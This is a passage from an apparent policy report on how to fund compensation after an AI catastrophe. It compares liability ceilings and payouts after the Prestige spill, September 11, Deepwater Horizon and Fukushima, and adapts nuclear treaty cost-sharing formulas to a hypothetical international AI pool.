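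Spain avoided most of the conflict between speed and equality by paying victims itself and then waiting for the fund's money. It could afford this because the spill cost little more than 0.1 percent of its GDP. In the worked example, the unpaid losses are $4 trillion, or 13 percent of US GDP, and the federal government, which would have to step in, has already promised almost all the money in the fund. The federal government could still make state and local governments wait, though those with damaged hospitals and water systems might need the money as urgently as any family.

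### Is it fair to bar further lawsuits?

Shipowners defend their limit as part of a bargain. The International Chamber of Shipping's *ICS Strongly Criticises ‘Prestige’ Judgement by Spanish Supreme Court* calls limits the "essential quid pro quo" for accepting liability without fault. But governments made that bargain without asking the fishermen of Galicia whether they would accept 15 cents for each euro they claimed.

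The fishermen did gain something from the fund, which began paying in 2003, ten years before the criminal court acquitted the master and awarded nothing. If victims had depended on proving fault, they would have waited until at least 2016. Even then, they might have had a judgment against a company with few assets, since owners often put each tanker in a separate company.

This defense is weaker for AI, because the largest developers have far more assets than the owner of one old ship. If victims of the $5 trillion loss could sue for more than the ceiling and collected $300 billion from the developer responsible, their recovery would rise from 20 to 26 cents on the dollar. Barring those suits would leave that money with the developer's shareholders and creditors, even though they chose to take the risk and the victims did not.

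Under the oil treaty, an owner loses its liability limit if it acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. An AI law could make a similar compromise by capping what a developer owes without proof of fault but letting victims sue a reckless developer for the rest. Such cases can take decades, as the *Prestige* litigation did, so payments from the fund should not have to wait for them. The law should also state that the insurer keeps its limit even if the developer loses its own, or insurers may refuse to offer cover.

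Victims who never consented to the risk could also be paid first. A business that used an AI model to cut costs accepted some of the risk and could have negotiated over it, while a patient whose hospital lost power had no choice. None of the nuclear laws in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's comparison ranks victims this way. If bystanders held $2 trillion of the $5 trillion in claims and came first, they would receive 50 cents on the dollar and commercial users would receive nothing. That is probably too harsh, since thousands of small firms use AI through ordinary software and may not know which model it runs on. Reserving part of the money for bystanders, as the Dutch do for the injured, would protect them and still leave something for those firms.

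## September 11, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, where payments went past the legal limit

The international oil fund kept to its ceiling after the *Prestige* spill, but payments after three larger disasters went far beyond what the law had required beforehand. The U.S. Treasury paid after September 11, BP after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and Japan's government and electricity customers after Fukushima. If payments usually exceed the legal limit after large disasters, the $1 trillion ceiling in the worked example is a poor guide to what an AI catastrophe would cost the state.

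### September 11 and a fund without a limit

Lawsuits over the September 11 attacks could have bankrupted the airlines. Within eleven days, Congress passed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001), which limited what each airline owed victims to the liability insurance it already held. It also gave the industry $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in federal loan guarantees. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Claimants gave up their right to sue the airlines, and in return they did not have to prove negligence.

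Congress put no limit on the fund's total cost or on any single award. It made the payments an "obligation of the Federal Government", payable without waiting for an appropriation. The health insurers later won their case on similar wording. But Congress capped the loan guarantees and required officials to budget for their expected cost.

The Act also covered attacks in the following 180 days. The transportation secretary could cap an airline's liability to people other than its passengers at $100 million, and the government would owe everything above that. Congress authorized this open-ended indemnity less than two weeks after September 11, when the industry was close to collapse, and charged no premium for it.

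Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, had to put a price on each life. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report*, describe the standard calculation for someone who died:

1. Take the victim's yearly earnings after tax, ignoring any income above $231,000.
2. Project them over an average working life, with normal raises and some unemployment. Subtract what the victim would have spent on themselves, and convert the result to today's money.
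3. Add $250,000 for the victim's suffering, and $100,000 each for a spouse and every dependent.
4. Subtract life insurance, pensions and similar payments.

The last step saved the Treasury $2.9 billion across all claims. Awards still rose steeply with income, even though Feinberg's income limit narrowed the gap:

| Victim's yearly income | Death claims | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $0.8 million |
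| Under $25,000 | 163 | $1.1 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.5 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.3 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.4 million |
| $500,000 or more | 166 | $5.3 million |

The fund paid $7.05 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. Death awards averaged $2.08 million and injury awards about $393,000. Ninety-seven percent of the families who had lost someone took part, and claimants received their money an average of 261 days after submitting the form.

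Feinberg came to think that equal payments would have been better. Firefighters' widows asked him why they were getting less than stockbrokers' widows, and families who had bought life insurance resented having it deducted from their awards. Individual awards were also expensive to calculate. Running the fund cost $86.9 million, or about $11,700 for each claim it received. At that rate, handling ten million claims after an AI catastrophe would cost $117 billion.

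### The limit that Congress removed

The first fund closed to new claims in December 2003. By then rescue workers and people who lived near the World Trade Center were falling ill from the dust, and in 2011 Congress reopened the fund for them, this time with a limit of $2.775 billion. Szymendera (2024) reports in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, a briefing for Congress, that lawmakers added $4.6 billion for new claims in 2015, which brought the total to $7.375 billion.

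That was not enough either. In February 2019 the fund announced it would cut awards by 50 percent for people who had already filed and by 70 percent for those who filed later. Sick firefighters and police officers went to Washington to protest, and in July Congress removed the limit. People can now file claims until October 2090.

By the end of August 2026 the reopened fund had received 112,302 claims and awarded $18.56 billion, nearly seven times its first limit, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *VCF Program Statistics* (2026). The *VCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that new claims rose from about 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025. Illnesses linked to the attacks have now killed more people than died on the day.

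The 2011 limit was too low partly because nobody then knew which illnesses would count. The law that reopened the fund listed no cancers, but in 2012 health officials added more than 60 types. Claimants do not have to prove that the dust caused their cancer, but they must show enough exposure. For someone who searched for survivors in the first four days, the usual minimum is four hours at the site. Victims of an AI-designed pathogen might also develop illnesses that no one foresaw when Congress set a limit on their compensation.

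The September 11 fund is the best evidence that ceilings fail, because Congress set the limit and then abolished it when victims faced cuts to their awards. But those awards came to only $18.56 billion over 15 years. A government that spends $7.4 trillion a year can easily afford that, so the case does not show that Congress would also lift a limit if awards reached $4 trillion.

### Deepwater Horizon and a cap that BP gave up

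In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest oil spill in U.S. waters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* (2010), the law required the companies responsible to pay the full cost of the cleanup but limited what they owed for economic damages, such as fishermen's lost income, to $75 million. A separate trust fund, financed by a tax on oil, could provide up to $1 billion more per spill.

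On 16 June, BP's executives agreed at the White House to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. BP would pay $5 billion a year for four years and set aside $20 billion of U.S. assets as security, according to a White House fact sheet. It also promised not to invoke the liability cap. An independent administrator would decide claims, and his decisions would bind BP but not the claimants, who could still go to court.

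Gulf residents had told President Obama that BP was paying too little and too slowly (Insurance Journal, 2010). His adviser Carol Browner said that the White House had "driven" BP's agreement to a $20 billion claims fund and that she doubted BP would have acted on its own (UPI, 2010). Obama stressed that the $20 billion was "not a cap" (Ydstie, 2010).

BP gave up less than it seemed to, because the cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent, committed willful misconduct or broke safety rules (PBS, 2010). In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent. BP would probably have lost the cap's protection in court anyway, so the political pressure mainly made it pay sooner. Feinberg, who also ran the spill's compensation program, had paid about $6 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses by early 2012.

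The agreement also depended on BP's wealth, because a small drilling company would have gone bankrupt long before covering the full cost. PBS's *BP, Obama Agree on $20 Billion Fund for Oil Leak Claims* (2010) reported that BP would suspend its dividend, invest less and sell $10 billion of assets. *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* (Ramseur, 2011) cites BP's early estimate of $41 billion for the whole disaster, including cleanup and penalties. By 2018 BP put the total at about $65 billion.

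Congress never removed the cap. A House bill to do so did not become law, and regulators have since raised the amount only with inflation. If a careful company causes the next spill, the limit that BP waived could therefore apply to victims' claims.

BP's $20 billion trust happens to equal industry's whole share in the worked example. A rich AI developer might agree to pay more than its share, as BP did, but an indemnity would make that less likely. The White House could press BP because BP owed the money, whereas under the AI scheme the government would already have promised to pay in the developer's place.

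### Fukushima and an operator too important to fail

In Japan the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for accidents without limit, whether or not it was at fault. In 2011 the operator also had to have ¥120 billion of financial cover for each large plant. Private insurers provided this cover for ordinary accidents but not for earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government covered those under an indemnity contract. For damage above ¥120 billion, the law said only that the government would give the operator whatever help the government considered necessary, with parliament's approval. Like the pledge in the Price-Anderson Act, this provision didn't specify an amount.

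In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), faced far more in claims than it could pay. The government owed ¥120 billion under its contract with the company. In December 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the disaster at ¥23.4 trillion, nearly 200 times as much.

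Letting TEPCO go bankrupt would have hurt the victims, because the company's bondholders had a legal right to payment before them. TEPCO also supplied Tokyo's electricity and employed the people who were trying to stabilize the reactors. So in September 2011 the government set up a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to keep TEPCO solvent. The money moves in three steps:

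1. The government gives the corporation special bonds, which it can exchange for cash as claims arrive. The limit on these bonds has risen from ¥5 trillion to ¥15 trillion.
2. The corporation passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims. TEPCO counts the money as income and not as a loan, so its debts do not exceed its assets.
3. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies pay the corporation a contribution every year, and it repays the government without interest.

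In 2012 the corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO's shares and took control of the company.

TEPCO began sending evacuated households ¥1 million each in April 2011, and by 2024 it had paid out more than ¥11 trillion, including money for decontamination. Different groups are meant to bear each part of the final cost:

| Cost | Estimate, December 2023 | Who is meant to pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
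| Compensation | ¥9.2 trillion | TEPCO and other nuclear companies, largely through electricity bills |
| Decontamination | ¥4.0 trillion | The corporation, from profits on its TEPCO shares |
| Storage of contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | Taxpayers |
| Dismantling the reactors | ¥8.0 trillion | TEPCO |

Taxpayers also bear the borrowing costs, since the government borrows the money and charges no interest on it. They may pay more than the table suggests. To make a ¥4 trillion profit, the corporation would have to sell its shares for about five times what it paid. If it can't, someone else will have to pay for the decontamination.

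The law made TEPCO liable for all the damage, but many of the people repaying the money had nothing to do with the accident, including customers of electricity companies whose own reactors never failed. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, while its lenders got their money back.

An American accident on this scale would leave a similar gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, releases from three reactors at one site would count as three incidents for part of the coverage, raising the industry's limit to $47.8 billion, roughly half of the damage Fukushima caused to the public.

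### Victims who waited or received little

Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting a government rescue "charity hazard". His underlying claim, that a government cannot credibly refuse to help, fits these three disasters well. But in all three, someone paid more than the law required, while in some other disasters victims got little or nothing for decades.

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and injuring hundreds of thousands. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. India's government passed a law to take over the victims' claims, asked for more than $3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. Most of the injured received 25,000 rupees, then worth less than $1,000, and a similar sum more than a decade later. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

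Americans harmed by their government's nuclear tests also waited for compensation. The government tested about 100 nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and people living downwind later developed cancer. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that they could not sue. Congress created a program in 1990 that paid them $50,000 each, but it left out people who had lived near the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in 1945. The 2023 Senate bill that budget analysts estimated would cost $147.1 billion would have covered them, but opponents objected to the cost and Congress dropped the provision. Congress added them to the program in 2025, 80 years after the test.

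Other victims of terrorism received much less compensation than those of September 11. Feinberg and colleagues point out that Congress created no comparable fund for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, or the bombings of two U.S. embassies in Africa and the warship USS Cole. Since 2015 some victims of state-sponsored terrorism have had a fund, which pays everyone the same percentage of their claim as money comes in, according to Edgeworth Economics' *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks*. The law firm Akin Gump's *Compensation for 9/11 Victims and Their Families* reports that victims of attacks other than September 11 have so far received 24 percent of their claims.

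### What decides who gets paid

Public attention only partly explains why some victims get a federal fund. The whole country watched the aftermath of the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, but the victims' families got no fund like the one created in 2001. Feinberg argues that September 11 was different because it shocked the entire nation, and that only this can justify the fund. He rejects the argument that Congress owed victims a fund because it had protected the airlines, noting that lawmakers could have capped the airlines' liability and left the courts to decide whether the cap was constitutional.

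He may be right about the justification, but protecting the airlines still helps explain why Congress acted so quickly. A legislature that takes away people's right to sue is under pressure to offer them something else. No industry needed such protection after Oklahoma City. An AI catastrophe would resemble September 11 more closely in this respect. If lawsuits threatened to close companies that much of the economy relied on, Congress would have a reason to protect the companies and pay the victims in the same law.

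A defendant's ability to pay helps victims only if someone can force it to pay. Union Carbide could have paid the Bhopal victims more than $470 million, but most of its assets were in the United States, and an American judge had sent their lawsuits to India. BP had large operations in the United States, where it faced a president, regulators and prosecutors who could do it serious damage. People abroad who are harmed by an American AI model might be in a position more like the Bhopal victims' than the Gulf fishermen's.

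A larger group of victims has more political influence but costs the government more to compensate. The government helped pay for the funerals of Americans who died of COVID-19. Paying the average September 11 award for each death instead would have cost over $2 trillion. Nobody seriously proposed this, partly because no company was to blame for the deaths. If an AI developer were legally responsible for a pandemic, the demand for full damages would be stronger, but the total would be just as hard to pay.

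It also matters whether people can trace the harm to one event. Residents downwind of the Nevada tests had cancers that could have had other causes, and so did many of the September 11 responders. The responders waited less than a decade for compensation, probably because they were famous, well organized and present at a place everyone recognized. People harmed slowly by an AI system, through bad medical advice or contaminated products, would have none of these advantages.

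The cases support a narrower version of Trout's claim. Governments find it very hard to refuse all help after a sudden disaster that harms their own citizens, especially when they also want to rescue an industry, but much easier to pay late, pay a fraction, or leave out victims who are foreign or whose illness is hard to trace. None of the three disasters shows that a state would cover a loss larger than it could borrow. Even Fukushima's estimated cost, spread over decades, is only about 4 percent of Japan's yearly GDP. A $5 trillion AI loss would exceed the ceiling by $4 trillion, or 13 percent of US GDP.

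### The bill above the ceiling

In the worked example, the government's legal debt stays at $980 billion after a $5 trillion loss. Its actual payments depend on how much of the other $4 trillion Congress decides to cover. The last column assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a loss each year.

| Share of the $4 trillion that Congress pays | Extra cost | Total federal cost | Expected cost per year |
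|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | $0.98 trillion | $0.98 billion |
| 10% | $0.4 trillion | $1.38 trillion | $1.38 billion |
| 25% | $1 trillion | $1.98 trillion | $1.98 billion |
| 50% | $2 trillion | $2.98 trillion | $2.98 billion |
| All | $4 trillion | $4.98 trillion | $4.98 billion |

Even if Congress covered only a quarter of the excess, the implicit liability would be slightly larger than the explicit one, and no budget score would include the implicit liability. If Congress paid half the excess, a premium of $0.98 billion a year would cover only a third of the expected cost, and taxpayers would cover the rest without charging developers for it.

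However, if the government charged developers for cover above the ceiling, developers and victims could fairly say that it had sold that cover, and the ceiling would be even harder to defend. Requiring developers to hold more capital or private insurance would reduce the taxpayer's risk without creating an expectation that the government will pay above the ceiling.

Congress could also decide in advance what limited help to give above the ceiling. Feinberg advised against passing a law for future attacks because he thought only the public's reaction to a particular disaster justified a fund like his. But without such a law, lawmakers have to set the terms in the first days of a crisis. In 2001 they agreed to a fund with no limit and an indemnity for which they charged no premium.

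His own suggestion of equal payments would make it easier to decide on payments in advance. He mentions the $250,000 that federal law then gave the families of police officers and firefighters killed on duty. At that rate, a disaster with one million deaths would cost $250 billion, compared with about $2.1 trillion at the September 11 average. A later Congress could still pay more, but it would start from an amount the country could afford, and budget analysts could include that amount in the scheme's cost from the beginning.

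## Nuclear treaties that share the cost among states

A government that cannot pay for a catastrophe alone could ask other governments to share the cost. Two nuclear treaties already require their members to do so, one among 13 European countries and one open to any country that accepts common rules on liability. The sums involved are small, but the treaties contain working formulas for dividing a cost among states.

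Both treaties build on the Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s. Under these conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault, and its suppliers are not liable. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and one country's courts hear all the claims and must not favor their own citizens. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from an industry group for nuclear transport, says the 1986 Chernobyl accident showed that damage could cross borders. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention, so victims in other countries had no claim under them.

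### Three layers in Europe

The Brussels Convention adds public money to the Paris system. Since January 2022, the amended treaties have provided up to €1.5 billion for each accident, in the three layers that NEA's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022) sets out:

1. The operator's insurance or other security pays at least the first €700 million.
2. The country where the plant stands pays from there up to €1.2 billion.
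3. All the member countries together pay the last €300 million.

The members divide the third layer by a formula. GDP decides 35 percent of it, and the thermal power of each country's reactors, meaning the heat they can produce, decides the other 65 percent. A country with 20 percent of the members' GDP and half of their reactor capacity would pay:

€300 million × (0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.50) = €118.5 million

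A country with the same GDP and no reactors would pay €21 million. When a new country joins, the third layer grows roughly in line with its share, so existing members owe about as much as before and victims get more.

Member states must pay once compensation reaches €1.2 billion, even if the operator still has money. Victims therefore do not have to wait for the operator to go bankrupt, but states may spend public money before the operator has used up its own assets, which CSIS wants an AI backstop to avoid.

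The operator does not have to pass on money from the two public layers until governments have supplied it. If a member state failed to send its share, the others could complain, but victims could not use the treaty to collect the missing sum from the operator. If damage exceeds €1.5 billion, a country may set its own rules for dividing the money, as long as they are fair and do not depend on victims' nationality or place of residence.

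### A fund for countries outside Europe

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) dates from 1997 and took effect in 2015. It is open to members of the Paris or Vienna conventions and to countries whose laws follow the same principles, such as the United States, Canada and India.

The country where the plant stands must first make at least 300 million special drawing rights available, or roughly £320 million. If that is not enough, the members pay into a shared fund. IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998), the text published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, calculates each contribution in two parts:

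- Each country pays 300 special drawing rights for every megawatt of its reactors' thermal power.
- The members then raise another 10 percent of that total, which they divide in proportion to their assessments for the United Nations budget. These depend mainly on national income.

Suppose the members have 100,000 megawatts of reactor capacity between them. The first part, which is shared out by capacity, raises 30 million special drawing rights (SDRs), and the second, which is shared out by UN assessment, raises 3 million. A country with 20,000 megawatts and a tenth of the members' UN assessments would pay 6 million SDRs towards the first part and 0.3 million towards the second, or 6.3 million in total. At these rates, a large reactor of 3,000 megawatts adds less than £1 million to its country's bill.

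The treaty also limits what a country pays for an accident in another country. Its share of the total cannot exceed its UN assessment plus 8 percentage points, although the limit rises once the members' combined reactor capacity is large enough. A country with a 22 percent assessment would pay at most 30 percent. This mainly protects the United States, which has far more reactors than any other member.

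Half of the shared fund is for victims anywhere in the member countries, and the other half is only for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Without that rule, a badly damaged country could use up the whole fund on its own people. But if that country had committed at least 600 million special drawing rights of its own before the accident, available to foreign victims on equal terms, victims anywhere in the member countries can claim from the whole fund.

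In 2025 the British government estimated the nuclear compensation convention's fund at about £120 million per accident and Britain's share at about £6.6 million (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, 2025). Although this commitment is small, HM Treasury approved it as a contingent liability.

### Twelve members and an argument over £4,000

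Britain became the twelfth member of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage on 1 January 2026. The others are Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. China, South Korea and South Africa have similar laws at home but, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute, have not joined any of the nuclear liability treaties.

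Less than two weeks after Britain joined, the members agreed to stop charging countries that have no reactors. The Embassy of Ghana in Vienna explained that fear of having to pay had kept African countries out, and only three have joined. Yet the change will cost the fund almost nothing. Benin and Montenegro are the only members without reactors, and together they would have owed about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). Larger countries without reactors would have owed more, but still very little.

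The amendment takes effect only when every member has ratified it. An AI treaty with the same requirement would be hard to update, because a single member could block a change to the formula for years.

### How little money the treaties share

The table compares the money available under the treaties with the damage Fukushima did to the public, which now exceeds $90 billion. Dollar amounts are approximate.

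| Source of money | Amount | Share of $90 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels Convention, all three layers | €1.5 billion ($1.7 billion) | 2% |
| Brussels Convention, the part all members pay | €300 million ($350 million) | 0.4% |
| CSC, minimum from the home country | 300 million special drawing rights ($420 million) | 0.5% |
| CSC, shared fund | £120 million ($160 million) | under 0.2% |

Countries can promise more than these minimums. The American industry's ceiling is $16.3 billion, and operators in Germany, Japan and Switzerland have unlimited liability. But other countries provide very little of the money under either treaty.

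Governments join the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) mainly for its legal rules. After the Fukushima accident, several groups went to American courts to sue the plant's operator and the company that had supplied reactors. Japanese law made the operator solely responsible, but no treaty then obliged American courts to send the cases to Japan. When the British government explained to Parliament why it wanted to join the CSC, it said the lawsuits had failed, but only after almost ten years and large legal fees. It hoped investors and suppliers would be more willing to build reactors in Britain if they knew nobody could sue them abroad.

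The rules are less attractive to victims, who may have to claim in a foreign court, from one company, under a liability limit that another country's parliament set.

### The American share and the suppliers who do not want to pay it

Congress decided in 2007 that taxpayers should not bear the American share of the CSC fund. If an accident abroad triggers a payment, the government will pay first and then collect the whole amount from American companies that export nuclear equipment and services. Congress told the Department of Energy to write a formula for dividing the bill among these companies according to the risk each one creates.

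In December 2014, the Department of Energy proposed a rule with two possible ways to charge companies, one based on the risk of the particular goods they export and the other on the risk of the type of nuclear facility they supply. According to the department's *Section 934 Report* (2018), companies objected that they could not predict what they would owe, that the department had too little evidence for its risk ratings, and that other countries did not charge their suppliers. They also wanted a limit on each company's payment, but the department pointed out that any limit would increase what other companies owed.

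In 2018 the department still expected to finish the rule and planned a second proposal. In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported that the formula was still under development, more than 17 years after Congress asked for it. Until there is a formula, the government could owe money to the fund without a settled way to recover it.

If officials could not agree with industry on how to divide part of a £120 million fund, it would be unwise to wait until after the treaty and the catastrophe to set the formula for a much larger AI fund. AI developers would have more at stake and at least as much reason to dispute their risk ratings. A crude formula in the original law, such as a share of revenue, would be less fair but would probably raise the money sooner.

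### What an AI pool would cost each country

No detailed proposal for an international AI compensation fund seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Trout et al. and CSIS propose AI backstops that would each rely on one government. But the CSC's formula is easy to adapt, and doing so shows what an international fund would involve.

Suppose countries agree to raise $100 billion after an AI catastrophe. They divide 90 percent of it by each country's share of AI computing capacity and 10 percent by UN assessment. A country with 60 percent of the computing and a 22 percent assessment would pay:

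$90 billion × 0.60 + $10 billion × 0.22 = $56.2 billion

All the inputs are invented, including those for the other countries in the table.

| Country | Share of AI computing | UN assessment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 22% | $56.2 billion |
| B | 20% | 20% | $20.0 billion |
| C | 5% | 4% | $4.9 billion |
| D | none | 1% | $0.1 billion |
| All others | 15% | 53% | $18.8 billion |

This assumes that every UN member joins. If the countries that joined accounted for only half of UN assessments, Country A's share of assessments would rise from 22 percent of the UN total to 44 percent of the pool's total, and its payment would rise to $58.4 billion.

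Copying the CSC's limit on what a state pays for accidents abroad would change the result much more. Country A would then pay at most 22 + 8 = 30 percent, or $30 billion, for a catastrophe that began abroad. The other countries would not have to make up the difference, so the pool would shrink to $73.8 billion.

If the catastrophe began in Country A, the limit would not apply, but the pool would do little for its budget. The other countries would contribute at most $43.8 billion, less than 5 percent of the $980 billion federal layer in the worked example. If half of the pool were reserved for victims abroad, and they claimed all of that half, Country A would pay $56.2 billion while its own victims received no more than $50 billion. Its victims would receive more than it paid only if few people abroad were harmed. With no foreign claims, the members would need to raise just the first $50 billion,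 and Country A's victims would receive $21.9 billion from other countries.

The country with the most AI computing therefore has little financial reason to join. Countries C and D have a much stronger reason, since they would pay little and could claim far more than they paid if someone else's AI system harmed their people.

### Does computing capacity measure risk?

Reactor power is a crude but reasonable guide to nuclear risk. A country with more reactors has more chances of an accident, and a larger reactor holds more radioactive material. The formula ignores differences in safety, but officials can apply it without arguing about them.

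Computing capacity is a weaker guide to AI risk. A huge data center might only generate videos, while a much smaller one trains a model that can design pathogens. Better training methods also let developers build the same capability with fewer chips. Once someone has published or stolen a model, people can run copies in countries that contributed nothing to the pool. Companies can also rent chips in another country, so the host country may have little control over how they are used.

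Computing capacity may still be a fair measure of who benefits from AI and who can pay, which would justify using it to divide costs among countries. But a charge on all computing would give developers little reason to be careful, because a company that doubled its spending on safety would not reduce what its country owes. To give developers that reason, countries would need to charge them according to risk, as Congress tried to do with nuclear suppliers.

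Members of the nuclear treaties have to list their reactors and each one's thermal power, and other countries can object if they think a list is wrong. Chips are easier to hide than reactors, and companies replace them every few years, while reactors usually run for decades. A government might also treat the size of its largest computing clusters as a military secret. Members of an AI pool would therefore need to agree on inspections before they could trust the formula.

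### The home country of a model used everywhere

A reactor stands in one place, which settles who pays the home country's layer of compensation and usually which courts hear the claims. Suppose an American company trains an AI model in Norway and rents it out from servers in Singapore. A bank in Brazil then uses the model to run a system that fails in 20 countries. The United States, Norway, Singapore and Brazil could each argue that one of the others was the model's home country.

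If a nuclear installation is not in any country's territory, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) assigns it to the member country that operates it or authorizes its operation. An AI treaty could likewise make the country that licensed a model responsible for it, and require every developer to register a model in one member country before releasing it. This would work better than assigning responsibility by where the failure happened, because victims would know in advance where to claim.

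Companies might respond by registering in whichever country had the weakest rules or the lowest liability limit, as shipowners do. The treaty would need a high minimum for the home country's layer, so that a small country could not attract developers with promises it could not keep. Models that anyone can download and modify would remain a problem, because the original developer's country would be reluctant to pay for harm done by a version someone else had altered.

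The choice of home country would affect both the first payment and how the money is shared out, because under the CSC the country whose courts hear the claims decides the shares. If an American court applied a rule that paid injury claims first, a foreign company with a large financial loss could end up with almost nothing.

### Would the main AI countries join?

The CSC took almost 18 years to come into force, partly because it needed at least five members with 400,000 megawatts of thermal power between them. This problem would be worse for an AI pool, because so much of the computing is in so few countries. If Countries A and B stayed out and the others paid at the same rates, the pool would fall from $100 billion to $23.8 billion.

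Those countries might still join for the same reason nuclear exporters do. A developer whose model failed worldwide could face lawsuits in dozens of countries with different laws. A treaty that sent every claim to one court and capped total liability would be very valuable to that company, and its government might agree to contribute a large sum in return.

Countries that mainly use other countries' AI should be wary of this exchange. They would give up their citizens' right to sue at home, and a pool on the scale of the nuclear treaties would offer them little in return. A pool that covered 0.2 percent of a $5 trillion loss would provide $10 billion for the whole world. These countries would do better to insist on a large guaranteed sum and the right to sue a reckless developer for more.

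It is also uncertain how anyone would make a member pay. The CSC obliges governments to let contributions leave the country whatever their currency rules. But members may opt out of its binding procedures for settling disputes, and Britain announced that it would do so, as several others had. A government could gain popularity by refusing to send $56.2 billion during a national emergency, though refusing to send £6.6 million would hardly be worth the embarrassment.

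### When the same event harms every member

Pooling helps most when only one member is harmed. Suppose ten countries each promise $10 billion to a pool, an event causes more damage than the pool can cover, and the harmed countries divide the $100 billion equally. If one country is harmed, it receives the full $100 billion, but if all ten are harmed, each receives only the $10 billion it promised.

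| Countries harmed | Each one receives | Each one pays | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| 2 | $50 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| 5 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 | $10 billion | $10 billion | nothing |

If all ten member countries suffer equal losses, their payments to each other cancel out and none of them gains anything. The pool may do harm if countries have to borrow for it while lenders are panicking. Every member would be a correlated guarantor, exposed to the same disaster it insures against, as Britain was when it insured its own buildings against bombs.

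A nuclear accident usually damages one country badly and its neighbors less. The same might be true of some AI failures, such as an attack on one country's power grid or a fault in a medical system used by one national health service. A pool would suit these failures, but it would be nearly useless after an engineered pandemic or a fault in a model that banks everywhere relied on.

Members could reduce the problem by basing payments on each country's losses relative to the others', so that countries with light damage paid those with heavy damage. But they would have to agree on the measurement during the crisis, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its losses.

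Opening national schemes to foreign victims might achieve more than a pool. The CSC encourages this by relaxing its rules for a country that commits more of its own money on equal terms for domestic and foreign victims. If the United States gave foreign victims the same right as Americans to claim from the worked example's $980 billion, they could claim from a fund almost ten times as large as the $100 billion pool. American victims would then have to share that money, so Congress would probably agree only if other countries with large AI industries did the same.
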